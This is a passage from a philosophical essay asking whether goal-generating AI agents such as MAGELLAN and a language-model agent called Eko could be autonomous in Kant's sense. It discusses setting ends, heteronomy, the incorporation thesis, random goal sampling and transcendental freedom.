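The philosopher John Skorupski asked Reath whether a criminal could be satisfied in this way with the person he had become through crime. Reath sees nothing to rule this out, as long as other people can recognise the criminal's reasons, such as the skill and courage his work demands. He adds that for a Kantian no end is fully good unless it also meets moral criteria. Someone can therefore meet the standards of setting ends while failing to meet moral ones.

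Once Ana has judged the piano worthwhile, she may commit herself to it, and Reath thinks this gives her an additional reason to play. He compares commitment to legislation. Drivers may already have good reasons to get their cars inspected, but a law requiring inspections gives them a reason that doesn't depend on the merits of inspections and that rules out excuses such as the cost. Ana's commitment similarly rules out skipping practice because she doesn't feel like it this week. She may give up the piano if the pleasure fades for good, but while it remains her end, a lack of interest doesn't justify neglecting it.

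If committing to an end creates a reason to pursue it, people could apparently make foolish projects sensible by committing to them. Reath replies that the new reason adds nothing to the merits of the end. This reason is closer to a requirement of consistency, which Ana can meet either by acting on her commitment or by withdrawing it.

Reath sees a parallel here with moral autonomy, because Ana gives herself a kind of law when she commits herself. He also suggests that if the capacity to assess ends supplies its own standards, it is to that extent a law to itself. The parallel is limited because Ana made her law about the piano for the sake of an object that interested her and can repeal it whenever she judges that playing no longer suits her, neither of which is true of the moral law.

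### Humanity without personality

Kant appears to separate setting ends from moral capacity most sharply in the *Religion* (6:26–28). He lists three predispositions in human nature. Animality covers self-preservation, reproduction and sociability, and requires no reason. Humanity requires reason, but only reason that serves other incentives. Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive by itself. It belongs to human beings as accountable beings, and a being without it could not be autonomous.

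In the footnote that Kleingeld cites as a difficulty for constitutivists, Kant explains why he lists personality separately. The fact that a being has reason does not imply, "at least, not so far as we can see", that it can be moved by the mere thought that its maxim is fit to be a universal law. His example is a supremely rational being that seeks only the greatest sum of satisfied desires. Kant adds that we could never have reasoned our way to the moral law if it were not "given us from within".

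Taken together with the claim that humanity is the power to set ends, the footnote implies that a being could set ends without being autonomous. Some commentators regard this as a serious mistake on Kant's part. Kahn reconstructs their argument from the work of Allen Wood, and finds similar reasoning in Korsgaard:

1. A being that sets and organises ends must judge some of them better than others.
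2. To make such judgments, it must be aware of standards of value.
3. Morality is the foundation of all standards of value.
4. So any being that can set ends can recognise moral considerations and respond to them, and therefore has personality.

The reciprocity thesis seems to lead to the same conclusion, if a being that sets its own ends is free.

The third premise of the argument about value needs the most defence. The being in the footnote can already compare ends by how much desire they would satisfy, and Ana's test of reflective satisfaction is another way to compare them. Wood and Korsgaard would have to show either that these are not standards of value or that they ultimately depend on morality. Korsgaard's argument about conferring value could support the second option, since she thinks valuing our ends commits us to valuing humanity in everyone. But she reports that readers have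 asked why a person couldn't value only his own humanity.

Kahn agrees that any being that sets ends must be subject to the moral law, but he denies that the footnote conflicts with this. He argues that Kant uses "humanity" to mean the power to set ends in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, but that in the *Religion* it means only instrumental reason, which finds ways to satisfy desires it did not choose. A being with only instrumental reason could not set ends and would have no will in Kant's sense.

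Kant's wording supports Kahn. When Kant describes humanity in the *Religion*, he never mentions setting ends. The comparison he discusses there is between ourselves and others, and he says it leads to jealousy and rivalry. On Kahn's reading, the footnote is a reminder of how little we can know. Beings with purely instrumental reason are logically possible, and we might even be such beings, although Kant thinks we can't rationally believe we are.

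The being in the footnote is an awkward case for Kahn because it looks for means and also works out which end to pursue by adding up its incentives. Kahn could say that the sum determines the end and leaves nothing to choose, but he would then need to explain what choosing adds. Some philosophers also doubt that reason could be purely instrumental, a question Kahn calls contentious.

Jens Timmermann, whose view Reath discusses, ties ends to morality even more closely. He thinks that inclination determines all our non-moral ends and that we are free in adopting them only because we can reject them on moral grounds. On this view, humanity is the capacity to set moral ends. Reath finds this hard to reconcile with Kant's account of culture, which concerns ends of every kind.

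These readings support different conclusions about a goal-generating agent. If the footnote means what it first appears to mean, the agent could set ends in the full sense and still lack autonomy, so proving that it set ends would not prove that it governed itself. If Wood and Korsgaard are right, the same proof would establish that the agent could respond to moral demands, but it would be much harder to obtain. On their view, a system with no capacity to recognise morality would not be setting ends, however inventive its goals. Kahn would agree, and he can add that such a system might be the purely instrumental reasoner of the footnote, which is clever at satisfying its preferences but has not chosen any end.

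Setting ends concerns what one pursues, while autonomy concerns the law on which one acts, so the two capacities are different even if every being that sets ends is autonomous. In the same way, having a heart differs from having kidneys even if the same animals have both.

### From a law to a goal

Writers on AI often overlook this distinction. Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a machine could be autonomous in the philosophical sense, not only in the engineer's sense of working without guidance.

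1. Autonomy is the capacity to "give oneself the law", which means deciding by oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be.
2. A general artificial intelligence would develop an understanding of the whole world, including itself and the nature of goals.
3. What an agent takes its goal to mean, and whether it considers the goal valid, both depend on how it understands the world.
4. So a general AI might come to change its final goal as it learned more.
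5. So an AI could be fully autonomous.

Totschnig opposes what he calls the "finality argument", which he finds in Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never choose to change it. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips keeps making them until it has turned the whole universe into paper clips.

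Against this, Totschnig first argues that the meaning of a goal can shift. He borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Steve Petersen about whether a piece of bent wire counts as a paper clip if the universe contains no paper and no one to clip it. Defining the goal in technical terms wouldn't help, because those terms belong to scientific theories that the AI might come to reject. A chemist today could hardly carry out an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Totschnig then argues that a general AI would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals it considered valid.

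Neither argument establishes as much as he wants. Reinterpreting a goal is different from deciding on one. A doctor who learns that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers will change her treatment, but she has not taken up a new purpose. And an AI could know everything about how goals get their authority without that knowledge affecting what it pursues. Kant's footnote allows for a similar gap between having reason and being moved by the moral law.

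Totschnig moves from "law" to "goal" in his first premise. He refers to Kant's remarks about giving oneself the law (4:440–441) and then interprets this as deciding one's "goal or principle of action". The rest of his argument is almost entirely about goals. His example of autonomy is an agent that decides to devote itself to knowledge or justice, and he says that an agent with an immutable goal would not be autonomous.

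Kant would disagree on both points. Someone may devote her life to knowledge simply because she loves it, and her principle then comes from an object she wants. Kant also thinks human beings have an immutable goal. They can't help wanting to be happy, and in the *Religion* he calls happiness their "subjective final end". He doesn't think this prevents them from being autonomous, because they can still refuse to pursue happiness on a maxim that fails the moral test.

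Totschnig could reply that he is describing how philosophers generally use the word "autonomy" rather than interpreting Kant. His discussion of validity comes closer to Kant, since an agent that asks whether a goal is valid has begun to think about principles. He considers four possible sources of value: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its subjective will. Totschnig says that a change of goal would show full autonomy whichever of these is correct. It would show autonomy in Kant's sense only if the agent's own reason were the source.

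Some recent work still equates autonomy with choosing goals. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), for example, defines fully autonomous AI as AI that can develop its own objectives, and argues that nobody should build it. Segerdahl (2022), a research ethicist responding to Totschnig, suspects that participants in the debate are trying to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he doubts that this is a meaningful aim.

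The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that AI systems may change their goals, but on more mundane grounds. The finality argument assumes that an agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly. Real systems have imperfect models of the world, so one might alter its utility function (the formula by which it scores outcomes) without foreseeing the change. Many systems also don't simply maximise expected utility. They may settle for a good enough action when time is short, or avoid risk, so they might even choose an action that they expect to change their goal.

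Dennis, however, denies that an agent must be able to change its goal in order to be fully autonomous. For example, an AI whose fixed goal is to serve humanity might make paper clips until there are enough and then find something more useful to do. Dennis thinks many lay people would call this system fully autonomous, and that it isn't clear philosophers could show them to be wrong.

A system that changes its utility function by mistake acquires a new final goal, but it has no more governed itself than a person whose tastes change after a blow to the head. So changing one's final goal is not sufficient for autonomy, and if Dennis is right about the AI that serves humanity, it isn't necessary either. Kant would agree that a fixed goal is compatible with autonomy, though his reason has nothing to do with flexible behaviour. He would ask which maxims the system acts on when it serves humanity,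 and whether it could reject one of them because it was unfit to be a universal law.

### Ends or targets

MAGELLAN, the agent that practises whatever it is getting better or worse at, has targets and a procedure for choosing among them, but it never assesses whether growing plants is worth doing. If the researchers had put a pointless goal on the list, its measure of learning progress would lead it to practise that goal just as readily. It also lacks anything like commitment in Reath's sense. Ana keeps practising through a month without improvement because the piano is her end, whereas MAGELLAN moves most of its practice elsewhere when progress stops. It keeps the same goal throughout an attempt only because the program draws goals between attempts.

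MAGELLAN has acquired a target but has not set an end in Kant's sense, because it has no way to consider whether its aim is worth having or to give it up. This is true even if its real aim is to become competent at everything and plants and animals are only means to it, which would explain why it switches so freely.

Eko, the language-model agent on the island, is a better candidate. Agent 12's use of its list of past drawings looks like a small example of fitting ends together. The audit of the juggling record looks like self-criticism, but it checked whether the record was genuine, not whether juggling was worth doing. It is also hard to tell whether commitment or the automatic messages made the agents persist.

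The researchers erased single beliefs from an agent's notes. They could also erase a project that the agent had recorded as its own, and then offer it something newer to do. Suppose the agent stayed with the project when the entry was there and abandoned it when the entry was gone, but could also drop the project when it found a good reason to. The entry would then have much the same effect as one of Reath's commitments. This still wouldn't show that the agent considered the project worthwhile, because a language model with the note "finish the tower" might keep building simply because it was trained to follow written instructions.

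## Why inner desires count as heteronomy

A person who does what she wants, without pressure from anyone, may still fail to govern herself in Kant's sense. Kant calls a will heteronomous when it takes its principle from an object of desire and not from its own lawful form. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he writes that in such a will "the object through its relation to the will gives the law to it" (4:441). This is so even if the desire is her own and nobody put it there. Since *heteros* is Greek for "other", Kant has to explain how a person's own desire can count as something other than her.

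### How my nature could give me the law

He argues for this at 4:444 of the *Groundwork* and in the first two theorems of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), at 5:21–22. Together, the two passages give roughly the following argument.

1. If I adopt a principle because I want some object, the object moves me through the satisfaction I expect from it.
2. Whether an object satisfies me is a fact about how I am constituted, which I can learn only from experience.
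3. So the principle guides me only because I happen to be constituted that way.
4. So my nature gives the law, and my will only carries it out.
5. An autonomous will is a law to itself, so a will that rests its principle on a wanted object is heteronomous.

Kant's example is a man who tells the truth to protect his reputation. If he stopped caring what people thought of him, he would lose this reason to be honest. His rule is a hypothetical imperative, which requires an action because he wants something else. A categorical imperative would forbid lying even if it brought him no disgrace.

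Acting on more refined desires is also heteronomy. Kant describes a man who returns an instructive book unread so as not to miss a hunt, and who turns away a beggar because he has just enough money for the theatre. The man can weigh reading against hunting, and charity against a play, only because all of them attract him in the same way, by promising some amount of pleasure. Kant compares him to someone who needs gold to spend and doesn't care whether it came from a mountain or from river sand. Even if all rational beings enjoyed exactly the same things, Kant says, that would still be a contingent fact about them, and acting on it would be like yawning when others yawn.

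Kant later classified all the theories that he thought based morality on heteronomy. An editor's note in the *Groundwork* lists them with the thinkers Kant associated with each.

| | Internal source | External source |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Physical feeling (Epicurus), moral feeling (Hutcheson) | Education (Montaigne), the civil constitution (Mandeville) |
| Objective | Perfection (Wolff, the Stoics) | The will of God (Crusius) |

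Half of these sources are inside the person, so being internal was never enough for autonomy.

The premise about satisfaction is too strong. A mother who knows she will die before her daughter's education begins, but saves for it anyway, isn't seeking any satisfaction from it. But the argument can do without this premise. The mother saves because she cares about her daughter, and her caring is still a fact about her constitution. The later steps rely only on that fact.

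A follower of Hume would object to the fourth step instead. On this view, I am my desires and dispositions, so a law that comes from my nature comes from me. Kant answers that reason can't regard its own judgments as steered from elsewhere, so a rational being must regard itself as the author of its principles (4:448). When I deliberate, my desires are among the things I judge, and I identify with what judges them. The Humean can reply that the judging is only another desire. Kant can rule this out only if reason can move us without help from any desire, and he admits that otherwise there is no higher faculty of desire. The argument therefore shows that desires alone can't make a will autonomous, but it doesn't show that any will is autonomous. Some recent philosophers hold that a desire becomes fully one's own when one endorses it, but Kant would ask what principle the endorsement rests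 on.

### Rewards computed inside the system

An intrinsic reward is a training signal, such as novelty or progress, computed from the agent's own learning or experience instead of from an outside task. Researchers who define autonomy by goals that come "from within" treat this as an important difference. If Kant is right, moving the signal inside the system doesn't change its role. A reinforcement learner would adjust itself in the same way if a person had typed in the same rewards.

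MAGELLAN uses learning progress to choose goals rather than to reward individual actions, but the same point applies. If its designers had reversed the rule, so that the program favoured goals on which its competence stayed the same, it would spend its time grasping objects it could already grasp and trying to raise lions without water. Nothing in the program would flag this as a mistake. The program follows learning progress only because its designers built it to do so.

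Kant discusses a similar case, the pleasure people take in exerting their powers, overcoming obstacles and cultivating their talents. He grants that these joys are finer than most because they are more under our control and increase our taste for them. But we must already be disposed to enjoy them, so he thinks they determine the will in the same way as any other pleasure. He compares people who think otherwise to amateur metaphysicians who imagine matter so fine that they mistake it for spirit. Similarly, an engineer who rewards an agent for growing competence instead of game points may make it much more capable and versatile, but the agent still acts on a drive.

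Only the structure of Kant's argument applies to MAGELLAN, because there is no reason to think that the system enjoys making progress. A contingent fact about how it is built determines what it pursues, so having an internal drive doesn't show that it governs itself. Nor does this show that it has a heteronomous will, since it may not have a will.

### Acting on a desire is still a choice

In the *Religion* (6:23–24), Kant says that an incentive can determine a free will only if the person has incorporated it into her maxim, that is, made acting on it her general rule. Kant can therefore blame a man who borrows money on a false promise. If desires made people act without their choosing to, as the argument so far seems to suggest, the man would be no more to blame for borrowing the money than for sneezing.

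Henry Allison named this the "incorporation thesis". In a passage that Viljanen quotes, Allison explains that a desire becomes a reason for acting only when the agent adopts a rule to satisfy it. The desire can't cause her to adopt the rule, and Allison describes adopting it as "an act of spontaneity on the part of the agent".

In one of Kant's examples, a man has made it his maxim to increase his fortune by every safe means. He is holding money for someone who has died, and no record of the arrangement exists. His greed gives him an incentive to keep the money, but another man could feel the same greed and give it to the heirs. The first man keeps it because he has made enriching himself his rule. His will is heteronomous because his principle rests on something he wants, but he is responsible for keeping the money because he adopted that principle freely.

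Acting on an inclination is not wrong in itself. A hungry person who eats lunch has made her hunger part of a harmless maxim. For Kant, she goes wrong when she makes her obedience to the moral law depend on her inclinations, rather than acting on them only when the law permits.

Favaretto (2023), in *What Is It to Incorporate an Incentive into a Maxim?*, argues that incorporating an incentive means forming an interest on the basis of it, which doesn't require the agent to reflect on her inclination. This makes the incorporation thesis more plausible, because it no longer seems to over-intellectualise ordinary actions, such as reaching for a biscuit without consulting a rule. It also makes incorporation harder to detect, because there may be no moment of reflection to look for.

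A deeper difficulty is explaining why someone adopts one maxim and not another. Kant says that the ground of this choice can't be a natural impulse, or the choice would not be free. It must be another maxim, which needs its own ground, and so on without end. He concludes that the ultimate ground is inscrutable. He also says that we can't observe people's maxims, sometimes not even our own. So watching what a person or machine does isn't enough to confirm that they have incorporated an incentive.

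### Whether a machine is even heteronomous

If heteronomy involves a free choice, a machine may not count as heteronomous. Franz, in *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, starts from the view that AI systems operate only by hypothetical imperatives, which would make them heteronomous. He then questions whether they are heteronomous at all, since they don't seem to choose freely between hypothetical and categorical imperatives. He suggests they may be heteronomous in a derivative sense, as tools of beings that do set ends.

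The incorporation thesis gives Franz good reason for his doubt. MAGELLAN chooses a goal by a random draw weighted by its estimate of its learning progress, so it has no opportunity to accept or reject that estimate as a reason. The man with the dead owner's money could have refused to act on his greed, and his will is heteronomous because he acted on it.

Kant uses "heteronomy" more broadly in one place. He calls natural necessity "a heteronomy of efficient causes" (4:446), because in nature something else always determines a cause to act. MAGELLAN is certainly heteronomous in this sense, but so is any other natural process, such as a stone rolling downhill.

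Franz's suggestion that a machine is heteronomous because its users act on their desires is less convincing. By the same reasoning, a drone would be derivatively autonomous whenever a rescue worker used it purely from duty. Neither "autonomous" nor "heteronomous" seems to apply to a system like MAGELLAN, except in the broad sense of heteronomy that also covers stones.

The island agent Eko is a less clear case. It can write that it wants to do something and then write that it had better not. This at least resembles declining an incentive, but we can't tell from the sentences alone which maxim, if any, Eko acts on.

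### Arguments that a designed system can't be a Kantian agent

Several philosophers have argued that machines can't be agents in Kant's sense. Ryan Tonkens made an influential case in 2009, aimed at researchers who want to build ethical robots. As White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, reports it, part of the case runs like this:

1. A Kantian moral agent must be both rational and free, and so must be able to act wrongly.
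2. Engineers want a machine that always acts ethically, so they program it with rules that it can't break.
3. All its actions are then "predetermined by the rules that it was programmed to follow".
4. So it has no free will and isn't a Kantian moral agent.

Tonkens also argues that if engineers did build a free and rational machine, they would wrong it by creating it merely as a means to their own purposes. The machine would also be entitled to rights and a status like ours, which he assumes the engineers don't want to grant.

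White argues that we may even have a duty to create such machines. A simpler reply to the charge about means is that people have children for all sorts of reasons, including wanting help on the farm. Kant forbids treating anyone *merely* as a means, and whether parents do that depends largely on how they treat the child afterwards.

In *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) reject the philosopher Thomas Powers's suggestion that a machine could be an ideal Kantian agent because it would never suffer from weakness of will. They argue that this reverses Kant's view, in which moral reasoning involves a struggle between inclination and the law, and a person is autonomous when she chooses the law. An AI system has no inclinations or needs, so it can't go through this struggle. Even if it acquired practical reason by learning, they say, it would have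 neither a will nor autonomy.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan are right that Kant connects duty with temptation, but he doesn't connect autonomy with temptation in the same way. He describes a holy will as one whose maxims "necessarily harmonize with the laws of autonomy" (4:439). Such a will has no duties, but it is hardly less autonomous than ours. So the absence of inclinations would show at most that a machine had no duties. Lacking them wouldn't make the machine holy either, since a pocket calculator also has no temptations. Goal-generating agents are a difficult case for their argument, because engineers deliberately give these agents drives that play much the same part as inclinations.

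Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, offer three arguments. First, programmers choose a system's rules to make its users happy, so the system can at best act in conformity with duty, never from duty. Second, a programmer who tried to encode the categorical imperative would have to write it as a command for reaching certain goals, which would make it a hypothetical imperative. Third, they argue that AI systems are deterministic and never go beyond their initial programming, so they lack the power of choice that Kant's ethics requires.

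The second argument seems to confuse conditional instructions with hypothetical imperatives. An imperative is hypothetical when its authority depends on a desire, and one can't tell that from its grammar. Manna and Nath describe hypothetical imperatives as having an "if-then" format, and programs are full of conditional instructions. But "if you have made a promise, keep it" is also conditional, and it can bind someone regardless of what she wants.

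Their argument about duty confuses the programmer's reason for installing a rule with the system's reason for following it. A father might teach his son to be honest only because he is worried about the family's good name. The son may still grow up to be honest because he thinks it wrong to deceive people, and the father's motive doesn't make the son's honesty heteronomous.

As for determinism, AI systems no longer do only what their programmers foresaw. The island agents' mid-jump throws, for example, surprised the simulator's designers. But Manna and Nath could accept this, because a system can surprise its designers without having a free will.

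### Upbringing and programming

The case of the father and son points to a general reply, which one can call the parity reply.

1. People get their inclinations from nature, and many of their principles from parents and teachers.
2. If getting them from elsewhere ruled out autonomy, no human being could be autonomous.
3. Kantians believe that human beings can be autonomous.
4. So a designed origin doesn't rule out autonomy by itself. What matters is how an agent holds its principles.

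Hooker and Kim quote the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who writes that our genes, our upbringing and society have conditioned us to restrict our choices. White applies the point to Tonkens, arguing that because Tonkens draws heavily on the Kant scholar Onora O'Neill, he wasn't being autonomous by his own standard when he denied autonomy to machines.

Kant can accept this reply, even though he lists education as a source of heteronomy. He objects to the theory that duties bind us *because* we were brought up to accept them. Someone can learn honesty from her parents and later see for herself that she couldn't will a law of lying. In the same way, children learn from a teacher that seven eights are fifty-six, but the teacher's saying so doesn't make it true. In the *Religion*, Kant says that nature equips us with predispositions and that each of us must still make himself good or evil.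 He even thinks that nature gave us our rivalry with one another in order to spur culture. So if a machine isn't autonomous, the reason can't be that someone designed its drives with an aim in mind.

An example from Hooker and Kim helps show what "how an agent holds a principle" might mean. A driver once had a serious accident on a bridge and now avoids it. If the memory simply makes him turn off the road, it is a cause of his action but not a reason for it. If he reflects that crossing the bridge makes him nervous, and that he would rather not be nervous, he has a reason, even though it also originates in the accident. Hooker and Kim class the output of a robot's neural network as a mere cause, which is why they want the network to supply reasons as well.

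The parity reply defeats any argument that a system can't be autonomous simply because someone designed it, but it doesn't show that MAGELLAN is autonomous. People get their hunger from nature, but if the incorporation thesis is true, they don't also get a fixed procedure that turns hunger into action. MAGELLAN's designers supplied both the drive and the procedure, which left nothing for the program to adopt or refuse. The same would be true if its code had come together by accident, so the objection to its autonomy doesn't depend on its having been designed.

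The reply leaves the question open for Eko. Anthropic trained the underlying model, largely on text written by people, but a child also learns to talk about reasons by imitating adults. Eko would have a stronger case if there were evidence that it follows a principle because it finds the principle valid, and would give it up if it came to think otherwise. Departing from its training wouldn't be enough, since a departure can be a malfunction, as when a faulty calculator gets a sum wrong.

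The third step is the weakest because it assumes that humans are autonomous. Someone who doubts that people are free in Kant's sense can reverse the argument and conclude that neither people nor machines are autonomous. Kant replies that each of us has to regard herself as the author of her principles whenever she judges, a claim he doesn't base on evidence about human behaviour. I can find this out about myself by deliberating, but not about a machine. If a machine claimed to regard itself as the author of its principles, that wouldn't settle the matter, since a model trained on human writing would be likely to produce that claim anyway.

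## Freedom, spontaneity and random goal sampling

Manna and Nath denied that AI systems have the power of choice, partly because they considered such systems deterministic. But most goal-generating agents pick their goals partly at random, so the same agent could pick different goals in the same situation. This randomness can look like a kind of freedom.

### How a program draws a goal

Suppose an agent gives each of its possible goals a score, such as how much it expects to learn by practising it. If it always took the goal with the highest score, a goal with an unluckily low estimate might never get another try. Designers therefore often convert the scores into probabilities and have the program draw a goal. One common way to convert them is a formula called the softmax:

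P(g) = exp(s(g)/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(s(h)/τ) over all goals h

Here s(g) is the score of goal g, exp is the exponential function, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so the program nearly always draws the top-scoring goal. A high temperature shrinks those differences, so the goals' chances of being drawn are closer to equal. The scores below are invented.

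| Goal | Score | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a tower | 2 | 86.7% | 40.2% |
| Stack cubes | 1 | 11.7% | 32.9% |
| Throw a rock | 0 | 1.6% | 26.9% |

The program draws a goal by generating a number between 0 and 1 and choosing the goal whose share of that range contains it. Suppose the number is 0.90. At the low temperature, climbing takes up the range to 0.867 and stacking takes it up to 0.984, so the agent stacks cubes. At the high temperature, climbing and stacking together reach only 0.731, so the agent throws a rock instead.

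Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which uses a starting value, called the seed, to calculate a sequence with no apparent pattern. If engineers restore the agent to its earlier state and reuse the seed, it "chooses" the same goal again. They could replace the generator with a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, without changing anything else about the agent.

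*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) includes an agent that draws its goal from a softmax. MAGELLAN, by Gaven and colleagues, omits the exponential and draws goals in proportion to the learning progress on each. It also draws some goals uniformly, and the share of these draws has much the same effect as a softmax temperature.

Eko, the island agent, has no goal sampler. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that language models apply the softmax to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chance therefore affects the choice of every word. A different word early on can lead to a different plan, which probably helps explain why thirteen agents with identical starting conditions did different things. But *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that raising the temperature may change the wording without changing the action. For example, an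 agent that writes "I'll build a tower" may do the same thing as one that writes "Time to stack some cubes".

Random sampling doesn't even guarantee variety. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a game in which players repeatedly choose one of six potions and try to work out its recipe. Each model played 50 times at a temperature of 1. The 175 human players differed a good deal, and on average they spread their choices almost evenly over the potions. Runs of the same model were much more alike, and most models tended to pick the same potion repeatedly. Three of the five also favoured the potion at the top of the list, although its position was not a relevant reason to choose it.

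### What transcendental freedom requires

In Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), transcendental freedom is the power to begin a series of events without an earlier cause determining one to do so (A533/B561). Kant thinks that moral responsibility depends on it. Suppose earlier events made a man's theft inevitable. Those events were no longer in his power when he acted, so it is hard to see how he could have refrained, or why anyone should say that he ought to have.

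Being free in this sense is different from being unpredictable. Kant says that if we knew all of a man's motives and everything that could influence them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and he might still be free (5:99). Dice are hard to predict, but nobody thinks they are free.

Freedom from outside control isn't enough either. A clock moves its own hands, and a projectile keeps flying with nobody pushing it. Kant accepts that people call such motion free, but only in a comparative sense. Schaab, following the Kant scholar Karl Ameriks, adds that a transcendentally free will must be independent even of the features of our empirical nature that we think make us who we are.

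Some philosophers of Kant's time argued that human actions are free because ideas in our own minds cause them. Kant called this "a wretched subterfuge". Leibniz had described an automaton driven by ideas instead of matter, and Kant says that if our freedom were only of that kind, it would be "nothing better than the freedom of a turnspit" (5:97), a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once wound up. He thinks it makes no difference whether the inner causes are instincts or thoughts, because both result from earlier states that are out of our power by the time we act.

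MAGELLAN fits this description well. Its estimates of its own competence move it from one goal to the next, and those estimates result from earlier episodes.

Many philosophers still defend a version of the view that Kant attacked, now called compatibilism, which holds that an action can be caused and still be free. They would say that a turnspit is unfree because it can't respond to reasons, since it goes on turning while the meat burns. If they are right, a machine could be free without transcendental freedom. But it would have to respond to reasons, and drawing goals at random wouldn't help it do that.

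### Why a free will can't be lawless

On Kant's view, a machine would not gain the freedom that the turnspit lacks by drawing its goals from a physical source of randomness. No earlier event need determine which goal comes up, but Kant says that exempting a being in time from natural necessity would only hand it over to "blind chance" (5:95). He had already ruled out a lawless will in the *Groundwork*, because a will is a kind of cause and causes work by laws (4:446). This is the first step in his argument that freedom and the moral law imply each other, and one can accept it without agreeing that the law of a free will is the moral law.

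Physics gives some reason to doubt that laws must fix each effect. Half the atoms in a sample of radium will decay in about 1,600 years, but no known law fixes when any particular atom will decay. A goal sampler also follows a statistical law. Over many draws at the low temperature, the agent in the table will climb the tower about 87% of the time. So a random chooser isn't strictly lawless, but the engineers wrote its law, and that law gives the agent no reason to stack cubes today rather than climb.

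Suppose a juror can't make up her mind and secretly tosses a coin. Even if the coin frees her from whatever would otherwise have caused her verdict, the verdict is no more her own, because she didn't reach it by considering the evidence. Randomness likewise can't supply determination by reason, even though it can remove determination by causes. A pseudorandom generator doesn't even remove determination by causes, since the seed fixes every draw.

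A free agent can still use chance. Someone who likes two restaurants equally might toss a coin because she doesn't want to waste time on a trivial choice. The outcome is random, but she has adopted the rule of following the toss, which is what the incorporation thesis requires. Gaven and colleagues likewise had good reasons for making MAGELLAN draw its goals at random, but MAGELLAN itself never adopted that policy.

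### Spontaneity in thinking and in willing

Kant calls the mind's activity "spontaneity", in contrast to its passive reception of impressions through the senses. If I see smoke and judge that something is burning, I am connecting the smoke to a fire I haven't seen. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that the understanding brings what the senses provide under rules, while reason goes further and forms ideas, such as the idea of freedom, that the senses could never supply (4:452).

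This kind of spontaneity differs from randomness, since judging means connecting things according to rules. It also differs from free will. Spontaneous thought requires the ability to judge by reasons, and free will requires the further ability to act on reason's law, even against all one's desires. One can imagine a being that judges evidence well but always acts on its strongest desire.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant seems to argue from the spontaneity of reason to freedom of the will. A being that finds this spontaneity in itself must count itself as part of an "intelligible world", and so must think of its will as free. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he wrote more cautiously that we can't perceive how freedom is possible, and that the moral law is what entitles us to assume it. He added that if our actions, considered as they are in themselves, depended on a creator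 who had wound us up, self-consciousness would make each of us a "thinking automaton". We would then be deluded if we mistook our awareness of our own spontaneity for freedom (5:101).

One of the island agents audited its juggling record and cancelled it. This at least resembles judging, because the agent compared a claim with the evidence and withdrew the claim. Even if this was real judgment, it would be evidence only of spontaneity in thinking, and the agent might still be a thinking automaton.

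### Why determinism doesn't settle the matter

A defender of machine autonomy can use Kant's own theory to answer the argument from determinism. Kant holds that natural causes determine every human action as an appearance, meaning something we experience in time. A thief's act, for example, had sufficient causes in his past. But the same man is also a thing in itself, which isn't in time, and when he is considered in that way, nothing comes before his choice. So he can rightly say that he could have refrained from stealing.

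If this is right, showing that a program is deterministic doesn't by itself prove that it isn't free. An agent picks the same goal whenever engineers reuse the seed, but Kant would expect a person to make the same choice too if we could rerun her life under exactly the same circumstances.

Replying that engineers built the machine does not help either. Kant considers the worry that God, by creating us, made us marionettes like the mechanical figures of the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. He answers that God creates things in themselves, while the chain of causes in time connects only appearances. Engineers work in time, so what they do is part of the machine's natural history, just as what parents do is part of a child's. Kant thinks that such a history is compatible with the child's freedom.

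However, the reply only removes an objection. Kant believes that there is something in itself behind every appearance, including a stone, so this gives a machine no special claim to freedom. He bases our own claim to freedom on our awareness that we ought to do certain things, and a machine would need something comparable.

Kant's solution also raises serious difficulties. Scholars disagree about whether he believed in two worlds or in one world considered in two ways. On the first reading, he has to explain how something outside time can affect what happens in it. On the second, which Henry Allison defends, he has to explain how considering an action in a second way can make it free if the first way already accounts for it completely. Kant admits that we could never understand how freedom is possible, and claims only that it doesn't contradict natural necessity (4:456).

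### Acting under the idea of freedom

In another argument, at 4:448, Kant says that a being that can't act except "under the idea of freedom" is really free in a practical respect. He means that all the laws that would bind a free being also bind this one. He explains in a footnote that he argues this way to avoid having to prove freedom theoretically.

Suppose a psychologist with an excellent record tells Maria that she will break her promise to help a friend move house. Maria may believe the prediction, but she still has to decide what to do. If she stays at home because the psychologist said she would, she has still made a decision, and a poor one. While she deliberates, she has to treat the question as open and look for reasons on each side. Philosophers call this the deliberative standpoint.

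The obvious objection is that having to think of yourself as free doesn't make you free. Kant's thinking automaton would have to think of itself as free, but it wouldn't be. A Kantian can answer that the conclusion concerns only which laws apply to Maria, and that she can't decide whether to help her friend by appealing to doubts about her freedom. This seems right, but it leaves open whether it would be fair to blame her afterwards if she really had no choice.

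For machines, the argument implies that we need to find out whether the system has a deliberative standpoint, not whether something in it escapes causation. MAGELLAN doesn't seem to have one. It predicts its own success at each goal and then samples one, but it never treats what to do as a question that reasons could answer. Eko produces text in which it considers what to do next, so it might have such a standpoint, but the text could also be an imitation of how people write when they deliberate.

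### What behaviour could show

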